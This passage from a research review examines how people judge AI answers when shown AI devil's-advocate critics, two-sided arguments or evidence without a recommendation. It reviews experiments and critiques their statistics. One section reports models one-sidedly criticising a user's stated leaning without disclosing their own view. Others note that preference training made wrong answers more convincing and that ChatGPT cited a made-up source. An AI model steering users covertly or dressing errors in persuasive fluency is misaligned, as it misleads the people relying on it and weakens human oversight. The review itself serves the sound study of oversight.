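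Coppock reports an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans either read an opinion piece in favor of a flat tax or read nothing, and then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Republicans started out over a point more favorable than Democrats, but the piece moved both parties toward the policy by similar amounts, between half a point and a point. A second sample, of journalists, lawyers and other people who work on policy, showed the same pattern.

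Researchers disagree about whether polarization is an artifact. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and found that their attitudes became more extreme, especially among those who started with the strongest views. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separate people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who had no view and form a moderate one, and conclude that true polarization happens but is infrequent. The lopsided ratings, known as biased assimilation, are less disputed. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a study of how the public judges scientific experts, still describes them as well established.

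Discounting an objection is sometimes reasonable. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people who weigh evidence without bias can polarize. A reviewer who has checked an integral numerically has good reason to suspect an error in an argument against the answer, even before she finds it.

Most overseers have no stake in the answer to an integral, so this kind of bias should affect them less than it affects people arguing about the death penalty. The risk is greater when the overseer has already committed to an answer, like the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets who mostly rejected correct advice that conflicted with their first judgment. It is also greater when the question is political or the overseer wants a particular answer to be true.

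### A critic who is playing a part

An objection can also have less effect because of who makes it. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long doubted that an assigned devil's advocate affects people's thinking in the same way as a sincere dissenter. In 1998, she began testing this with three graduate students at Berkeley.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges that went from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages that each person saw from the others. In some groups everyone seemed to agree, while in others one member argued for a high sum. That member's arguments were the same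 whether they were presented as a sincere opinion or as those of a devil's advocate requested by the experimenter.

Afterward, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides and had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position and seemed to be persuading themselves that they had been right.

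Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes what she is arguing. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while the experimenters' accomplice typed objections from a script. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned side, or one known to agree with it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ on any measure.

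In the last comparison, the sincere dissenter and the third devil's advocate held the same opinion, everyone knew it, and they typed the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the devil's advocate to object, and surprisingly, that was enough to remove the benefit. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Someone playing a part won't change their mind whatever you say, so there is little point in working out a reply.

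Neither experiment measured accuracy. There is no correct amount to award for pain and suffering, and the best solution on a longer list may be no better than the best on a shorter one. Assigned critics did improve decisions in many of the management experiments, including one with a hidden profile, where the group could find the best option only by sharing what its members knew. This doesn't contradict Nemeth. Those experiments mostly compared an assigned critic with an expert report or an ordinary discussion, so an assigned critic may be better than none but still less effective than a sincere one.

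Other experiments suggest that real disagreement matters. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem in which they could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members had all started out favoring the same inferior candidate did badly. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three decided repeatedly how to divide money between two alternatives. When members had disagreed to begin with, assigning a devil's advocate made the group less likely to keep putting money into a failing choice, and role-playing seemed to work best where there was already some sincere dissent.

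Nemeth does know of one close substitute for a dissenter. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, people who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. As Nemeth describes it, the benefit comes from writing the memo, so someone who reads one written by an AI gets the arguments without having to do the thinking.

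### An AI in the critic's role

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test of an AI critic in a group. Groups of three people, recruited online, looked at profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, then saw the prediction of an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text chat, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority prediction became the group's decision. Each correct group decision earned a small bonus.

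The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weak spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten prior adult crimes from its training data. Its accuracy on such defendants fell to 48%, against 66% overall. Participants first practiced on eight cases, none from the weak spot, and RiskComp was right on 75% of them. They then judged eight more as a group, two of them from the weak spot. RiskComp was right on only 37.5% of the weak-spot cases in the pool and 62.5% of the rest, so a group that always followed it would have scored about 56% on average.

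A second AI, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, played devil's advocate, arguing against either the group's initial majority or RiskComp. The one-off critic posted three objections of under 20 words each before the discussion and nothing afterward. The interactive critic read every message but replied only when someone gave a reason for the view it was supposed to attack, challenging that reason in a sentence or two. In all, 350 people in 120 groups finished.

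| Critic | Groups | Change compared with no critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | |
| One-off, against the majority | 23 | None significant |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None significant |
| One-off, against RiskComp | 28 | Followed right advice slightly more (p = 0.062) |
| Interactive, against RiskComp | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |

Only RiskComp's interactive critic made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or roughly seven percentage points at most. The evidence for this gain is weak because the main analysis compared four critics with the control group on three measures, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one result this strong by chance more than 40% of the time.

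None of the critics significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI critic reduces over-reliance. Groups followed wrong advice somewhat less often with interactive critics than with one-off critics (p = 0.063). Oddly, the one-off critic of RiskComp seemed to make groups follow RiskComp's correct advice more often. Chance may explain this too, but people may also have found the objections weak and concluded that the advice was sound. Nemeth's participants reacted similarly to a devil's advocate, though they had no AI advice to defend.

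The interactive critic helped mainly on the ordinary defendants, and had no reliable effect on those in the weak spot, where groups most needed help. Chiang and colleagues point out that they had told the critic only what RiskComp recommended, and nothing about RiskComp's training data. One critic asked the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but this was of limited use because neither the critic nor the group had the information to answer it.

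The critics hardly affected how much work people felt they were doing, but groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 200 words more than groups without a critic, so the discussion still took more effort. They were the most accurate groups, yet they rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control group did (3.82 against 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. Here again, asking users how well a format works would have given the wrong answer.

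In the chat logs, the critic sometimes helped and sometimes wasted people's time. It corrected a misreading by pointing out that a defendant was 21, not a juvenile, and it pressed people for evidence when they speculated. It also repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the profiles. One group decided to ignore it, saying, "Let the devil dance by its own." Its replies sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on.

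Some of these faults come from GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper appeared in March 2024. A current model would repeat itself less and find better objections to wrong advice, but it would also write more convincing objections to right advice, so it could raise or lower accuracy. The participants were anonymous strangers with no expertise, and the researchers did not find out why some of them dropped out.

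Later work has mostly measured other things. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and colleagues put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one less powerful "junior". In one condition, an AI raised counterarguments to the majority view, usually as questions. In the other, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied. The private channel got juniors to contribute more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. The researchers were studying how people experienced the discussion, so these results can't show whether the groups reached better decisions.

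There is less evidence on AI critics for someone working alone. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people put together an investment portfolio with two kinds of AI assistant. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to explain their own plan and then commented on possible gaps in it. The comments led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants split evenly on which they preferred. With so few people and no single right portfolio, this is only a hint that criticism of a person's own reasoning can help.

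In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not test, a language model that acts as a critic for individual users by challenging the explanations other AI systems give for their outputs. Some of the objections they suggest would depend on the case. For example, the critic could report that two standard methods for identifying which facts drove a prediction disagree, or that a small change in one input would reverse the prediction. Such objections are more useful than general doubts because they would be true of some answers and false of others. Suh and colleagues also warn that in earlier research, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

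### Whether an AI critic escapes the insincerity problem

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would solve two problems with human devil's advocates: people often argue badly for things they don't believe, and they may worry that the group will reject them. A model plausibly avoids both problems, because it can argue fluently for almost any position and has no standing in the group to lose. But the mocking replies in the chat logs show that a fluent critic can still do the job poorly.

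The problem is harder to solve on the reader's side. Participants knew that the critic was a devil's advocate, and it appeared in the chat as a red skull. In Nemeth's second experiment, objections lost their benefit when people knew the critic had been assigned to object, even when the critic believed them. If people react to machines as they do to each other, they will discount an AI they know was told to object, however good its arguments are. Chiang and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the critics that attacked the majority had so little effect. Language models may not be creative enough to make a persuasive case for the minority view, and the criticism may have lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk.

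The experiment did not vary how sincere the AI critic seemed, so the idea that readers would discount it for being insincere is conjecture. They might judge its objections only on their content and not care whether software means what it writes. A direct test would show every reader the same answer and the same objection, but tell half of them that the AI was instructed to object and the other half that it had worked on the problem independently and reached a different answer.

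If readers do discount an assigned AI critic, they may be right to, since it would have objected to any answer. To address this, a second model could solve the problem without seeing the first answer, and the reader would see its objection only if the two answers differed. She would then know that at least one of the two solutions was wrong, which she can't learn from an objection written on request. This might also make her think harder, as a sincere human dissenter seems to, but that is again conjecture.

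## One model writing the case for and against its own answer

The simplest way to give an overseer both sides is to prompt one model to argue for and against its own answer, which requires no second AI system and no debate. Three experiments with people have tested some version of this, and taken together their results are less favorable than the most positive one suggests.

### One prompt or two

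Palod and colleagues used a single prompt to generate reasons why an AI's answer might be correct and reasons why it might not be. Readers saw both lists below the answer. DeepSeek R1 had solved the exam problems, and DeepSeek V3, a different model from the same company, wrote both lists, so strictly speaking, the model was not arguing against its own answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a factual claim and ten passages from Wikipedia. They asked it to explain in a short paragraph why the claim was true and, in a separate prompt with the same claim and passages, why it was false. Readers saw the two paragraphs side by side, without a separate verdict from the AI.

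The wording probably affects what kind of objection readers get. With a single prompt, the model has to say why an answer *might* be wrong, so it can just list possible mistakes, and its objections tend to be vague. V3 did this for the integral in the eight-format example. One mistake it listed, forgetting a factor of ½, would give a value that isn't among the four options, so it can't explain how the AI arrived at option A. With separate prompts, the model has to say why a claim *is* false, so it must give a specific reason, and it may invent one if no true reason exists. No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on the same questions.

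### Exam problems

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and gave them math, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering schools. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. Everyone saw the same four problems plus four that the researchers drew at random from a larger set.

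There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one saw a one-sided explanation, and one saw the cases for and against it. A fourth group saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the long and often repetitive text that the model generates before answering. The last group saw another model's summary of that trace, similar to what companies such as OpenAI show their users.

Besides accuracy, Palod and colleagues report *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

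false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

Half the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would score about 50%. In the table, discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
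| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |

(The appendix gives slightly different accuracy figures for some formats, such as 57.5% for the summary.)

People who saw both cases accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. Palod and colleagues conclude that this is the only format that improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their tables contradict "only", because readers of the raw trace were just as accurate and very slightly better at telling the two apart. The trace readers were mainly more lenient, accepting more right answers and more wrong ones. An overseer who worries more about accepting wrong answers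 than about rejecting right ones should still prefer the two-sided text, but she could also read the trace and be stricter.

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when shown two-sided text, the summary or the trace than when shown the answer alone. The summary raised acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2 points. The trace lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues, however, describe two-sided text as the only format that improved on the answer alone in both ways.

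The paper's third claim, that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the bare answer, does not hold under its own definition of false trust. According to a footnote, the bare answer had the highest false trust by that definition. The one-sided explanation lowered the share of accepted answers that were wrong, because it raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

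Several of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The appendix reports a test of them using mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for some people being better judges and some problems being harder. Judgments were significantly more accurate with two-sided text than with the bare answer (p = 0.032), but not significantly more accurate than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.464). People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with two-sided text than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than with the bare answer (p = 0.156). Two-sided text did not differ significantly from the trace or the summary on either measure.

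Even the two significant results are weak evidence. They come from twelve comparisons of people's judgments, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for that many. A simple comparison with the bare answer also puts the gain in accuracy at 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0 (p-value about 0.15). The regression's result is much more certain, which is odd because each person saw only one format, and in such a design, allowing for differences between people normally makes a result less certain. Two-sided text may well be better than a bare answer, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

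### People who know the answer and people who don't

Before seeing the AI's answer, people said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Each cell gives their accuracy, with false trust in parentheses.

| Format | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
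| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Case for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |

Two-sided text did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, presumably because they knew enough to check whether a suggested mistake had occurred. Palod and colleagues say that two-sided text also helps most when people cannot solve the problem at all, but for that group the raw trace had the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust.

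People who said they knew the solution were least accurate with two-sided text, at 61.5%, compared with 80.0% when they saw only the answer. A list of made-up errors could make someone doubt a solution they had understood. But few people said they knew a solution, and the 61.5% could come from just eight correct judgments out of thirteen, so the result is weak evidence, though it justifies a proper test with experts.

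Palod and colleagues also asked whether each text had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided texts and 56.5% of the traces. When they found a two-sided text helpful, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% when they didn't. But with traces, they were right 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they didn't, because they then rejected most of the answers. Perhaps R1's traces are harder to follow on problems that it gets wrong. If so, readers can take a confusing trace as a sign that the answer is wrong, and a tidy explanation doesn't give them that sign. This may be why the traces, which weren't designed for readers, matched a text written to help them.

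### Checking facts with ChatGPT

The earlier experiment by Si and colleagues involved 80 people, 16 for each format. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection of claims written to fool people. ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The researchers compared how well people judged those claims with how well they judged the ones where the verdict was wrong.

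| What people saw | Accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Case for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

In this calculation of d′, the AI's answer is the one-sided explanation's verdict, and anyone who reached the same verdict counts as accepting it, even in the groups that never saw it.

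When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who saw it judged claims less accurately than people who had no help. Showing both cases raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the one-sided explanation was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the loss outweighed the gain, and people who saw both cases were right about 69% of the time overall, compared with 74% for those who saw only one.

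Discrimination hardly differed between the two groups. The second paragraph made people follow ChatGPT less often, but it did not make them noticeably better at deciding when to follow it. The invented format X has a similar effect.

Neither kind of explanation was clearly better than the Wikipedia passages. People were about as accurate overall with the one-sided explanation as with the passages (74% and 73%), but they took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. Adding the explanation to the passages raised the time to 2.7 minutes without a clear gain. Two-sided text is about twice as long as one explanation, but much shorter than ten passages averaging 188 words each. People who read both cases slowly were no more accurate than those who read them quickly (r = −0.008), although 16 people are too few to rule out a real relationship.

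For nearly one claim in five, the passages found by the search lacked at least one sentence that a reader needed to settle the question. People did worse on those claims, and so did ChatGPT, which had written its explanations from the same passages.

### Has anyone replicated these results?

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly, but the exam study comes close to replicating the fact-checking study if we compare its two-sided text with its one-sided explanation. With the two-sided text, acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 11 points and acceptance of right answers by about 6. Si and colleagues also found drops in both, but the drop for right answers was smaller in the exam study and could be due to chance.

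Recchia and colleagues also tested a related format in their chatbot experiment, in which each question had two possible answers. Everyone made a first guess. Half of the participants then read a model's argument for each answer, and afterwards everyone questioned the chatbot for as long as they liked. The experiment used OpenAI models from 2023.

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, they did better on questions where the AI's answer was wrong (p < 0.001). They also moved less toward the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On average, reading and chatting multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who only chatted. Someone who started at 50% would end up at 74% after reading and chatting, and at 83% after only chatting.

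Their stated probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (p = 0.006). These scores are probably on the doubled scale, where saying 50% every time gives 0.5. The lower accuracy fits the smaller movement toward the AI's answer. When an AI is right three times out of four, as this one was, people who move less toward its answers get worse scores on most questions, even if they still favor the correct answer.

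In all three experiments, people followed the AI less often when they had also read a case against its answer. The evidence that they judged its answers more accurately is much weaker. Accuracy was about two points higher with two-sided output than with one-sided text or a chat alone in the exam study, four points higher in Recchia and colleagues' study, and five points lower in Si and colleagues'.

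### How readers choose between two cases

Si and colleagues asked people to explain their judgments. The most common reason, at 41.8%, was that one case seemed stronger than the other. One reader said the supporting text seemed to be "trying too hard". People also said that both texts pointed to the same answer, which made up 26.9% of the reasons. People who judged correctly often mentioned a factual or logical error in one of the texts. These percentages don't measure how often each reason led to a correct judgment.

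A careful reader can sometimes spot an error in an argument without knowing the subject or looking anything up. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. It cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and it said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict "more than 13".

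A different kind of failure made the two texts agree. One false claim was that the only verified original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* had sold for over a hundred thousand dollars. ChatGPT's supporting paragraph called the claim true but acknowledged that there was more than one sled. The refuting paragraph made the same point, so readers could see that the claim was false. In several other cases, ChatGPT ignored its instructions and called a claim true in the paragraph meant to refute it. This helped readers because it suggested that the model could not make a good case for the wrong side.

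Neither clue was available for the claim that Joe Torre had managed baseball's New York Yankees, led them to four championships, and ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. Torre ranked fifth, but the rest of the claim was true.

ChatGPT's supporting paragraph gave the years he managed the team and repeated that he ranked third. Its refuting paragraph confirmed the four championships but ranked him fifth. Both paragraphs attributed their facts to Wikipedia. Comparing them can help a reader see that the answer depends on the ranking, but not which ranking is right. Both paragraphs are consistent, and both rankings are plausible for someone with that many wins. ChatGPT's source for the false ranking was made up, and some readers believed it. The refuting paragraph may look better informed because it corrects a specific detail, but a model can generate a false correction just as easily.

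A skilled reader can check the integral for a sign error by going through the calculation, but she can't work out where Torre ranks by thinking about the two paragraphs. For a question like that, an overseer still has to look up the fact, though two-sided text can show her which one.

### Whether the clues survive in stronger models

Several of the clues that helped people in 2023 depended on GPT-3.5 doing its job badly, so a better model may remove them.

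In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They first made each model pick a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to argue for each side. Two AI judges rated every argument from −4, strongly for one side, to +4, strongly for the other. On average, asking for a side moved the rating 3.87 points from the midpoint toward that side, out of a possible 4. The side the model had picked made almost no difference to the ratings, so a reader of both arguments could not have told which side that was.

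These questions had no correct answer, and an issue such as canceling student debt has real arguments on both sides, while the claim that Torre ranks third has none in its favor. Models may still reveal their own view more often when arguing about factual claims, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

The models argued less evenly when a user described a decision, mentioned leaning toward one side and asked for help thinking it through. Their replies one-sidedly criticized the user's side 46% of the time if the model had picked the other side, and 16% if it had picked the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. A designer who asks vaguely for pros and cons may therefore get a hidden recommendation, while one who asks separately for the strongest case on each side will probably get two even cases. Evenly argued cases are not necessarily better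 for an overseer, because a model's own choice is evidence of the right answer when the model is usually right.

Mistakes may also become harder to spot as models become more accurate. Zhu and colleagues measured how well raters could judge models' answers from the models' justifications. Most of the raters were other AI models, whose judgments agreed moderately with those of students in the study. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for spotting their mistakes.

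Training on preferences between answers, a common way to make models more helpful, had a similar effect in one small model, Tulu 3.1. Zhu and colleagues examined its wrong answers to grade-school math problems that raters had failed to catch without a justification. Adding the justification led raters to catch 71.7% of these errors before the training and 60.2% after it. They think the training made the text around wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. They studied one-sided justifications, but the same fluency would presumably make the wrong half of a two-sided text harder to recognize.

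That leaves the reader's impression of which case is stronger, the reason people gave most often in 2023. This impression helps only if cases for true answers tend to be more persuasive than cases for false ones. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were very good at persuading people about answers to science questions, and the preregistered tests found no advantage for models that argued for the truth. Feedback on whether the model had been right before made people more cautious with an unreliable one, but their caution was "far from perfect". Readers might still notice a weakness by comparing two texts that they would miss by reading only one, as happened with Neptune, but an overseer who just picks the more convincing case may do little better than guessing.

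Better objections would contain information that the original answer lacked. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare a justification with other attempts at the same math problem and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed. Raters then judged answers from all three models in the test more accurately. Rewriting the text to be simpler or better organized did not consistently help. The method did not reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because a model can repeat the same false fact in every attempt. Raters judged factual answers consistently better only when a stronger model checked each statement and marked the doubtful ones. In the Torre example, such a check would mark the word "third" as doubtful, which would help a reader more than another fluent paragraph.

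## Evidence for and against with no recommendation

In the exam study, the AI gave an answer, and the cases for and against it appeared below. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the AI's answer. In this approach, called *evaluative AI*, the person picks a possibility to examine and the system shows evidence for and against it. The person can examine other possibilities the same way before deciding.

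Miller describes two imaginary friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. In other experiments, however, people's preferences have been a poor guide to accuracy.

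One of Miller's examples is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones without saying which is most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, color, scarring and bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent color change count against it.

The main argument for giving evidence without a recommendation is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. Ordinary explanations make this worse, because they argue only for the recommended option and against the others. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.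 This supports letting the doctor name a diagnosis before the tool responds more than it supports showing her everything at once.

Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions where the decision-maker is accountable and has time to explore. Miller also acknowledges a serious risk that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

### Adding up the evidence

To build such a tool, a designer needs a measure of how strongly each fact supports each possibility. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is

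woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ],

where P(x | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero means the evidence is uninformative. By Bayes' rule, the weight is exactly how much the evidence changes the logarithm of the odds:

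log odds after = log odds before + woe(h | x).

In an invented example, a third of the houses in a town are high-priced, so the odds that a given house is high-priced start at 1 to 2. A buyer learns three things about one house.

| Evidence | Share of high-priced houses | Share of other houses | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent construction | 60% | 15% | 4 | +1.39 |
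| More than 70 years old | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Has a fireplace | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| All three | | | 2.5 | +0.92 |

The evidence multiplies the odds by 2.5, from 1:2 to 1.25:1, a probability of about 56%. Because most houses in the town are not high-priced, the total can be clearly positive while the hypothesis is only slightly more likely than not. A screen that shows only the weights leaves out the starting odds.

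Adding the weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both among high-priced houses and among the rest. If builders put fireplaces mainly in well-built houses, the sum counts some of the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues suggest that people can adjust for what they know by multiplying each weight by how important they judge that evidence to be. A dermatologist, for example, might give zero importance to dense hair in a skin image. If the buyer ignores the fireplace, her odds are even. But she loses accuracy if she ignores informative evidence.

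When all the options start out equally likely, the model's prediction is the option with the highest total weight. Users can therefore work out what the model would have recommended by adding up the weights, even though the screen doesn't show a recommendation.

### Pricing houses

Le and colleagues had 302 people recruited online judge whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and rated how likely each price range was. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, and didn't tell participants this.

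One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction, so they had to guess which price range the weights referred to. The evaluative AI group saw the weights for all three price ranges and no prediction. In the table, over-reliance means choosing the same price range as the model when the model was wrong, even for people who never saw its prediction. Discrimination (d′) is calculated from the groups' average rates.

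| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative AI group agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction, and with somewhat fewer right ones. Discrimination more than doubled, so the evidence did more than make people suspicious. Withholding the prediction can't fully explain this, because people who saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction had the lowest discrimination of any group. The improvement seems to have come from being able to compare the prices, which took no extra time.

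The difference in Brier scores is small and less certain (p = 0.016 compared with the recommendation). All three groups scored worse than 0.25, the score from always saying 50%. This is partly because the model was wrong so often, but it means even the best group was overconfident.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence on all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. Some also noticed when the evidence was close. One wrote that "both medium or low could be viable" and chose medium because its evidence was more balanced.

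For another house, all the evidence about the medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone in the evaluative AI group chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Withholding the recommendation doesn't help in a case like this, because the evidence comes from the same model and contains the same mistake. To catch it, a person would need information about the house that the model lacked, or a reason to distrust the model on houses of that kind.

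### Estimating incomes

Kornowicz ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model that classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool correctly.

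The screens used SHAP values instead of weights of evidence. SHAP values divide a model's prediction into contributions from each fact. Bar charts showed the facts that raised the prediction on one side and those that lowered it on the other. The charts came with a written description because people in a pretest had struggled to understand them without one. The on-demand format, the closest to Miller's proposal, hid each side of the evidence behind a button.

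| Format | People | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on demand | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.154), but people in the three groups with evidence took significantly longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. Kornowicz concludes that evaluative AI did not improve decisions. Evidence on demand may even have made them worse. In a simple comparison, that group's average score was 0.057 worse than that of the group that saw only a recommendation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.09. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it picks the best and worst of five groups after the fact, and each person judged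 only four cases. Even so, the experiment gives no reason to expect that the on-demand format helps.

Kornowicz also recorded whether people opened the evidence. Of the 91 people who had the buttons, 57 (63%) opened it in every round. Most people who opened one side opened the other within a few seconds, so they rarely looked at only the side they liked. But such quick clicks suggest that they did not finish reading one side before opening the other. Clicks can show whether someone opened the evidence, but not whether they read it or thought about it.

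When people explained how they decided, those who worked alone mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while those with evidence on demand mentioned 1.6. About half of the on-demand group mentioned the AI, roughly the same share as in the other groups that had evidence. Kornowicz suspects that all the AI formats led people to hand over some of the thinking to the AI, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent.

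### Why the two experiments may disagree

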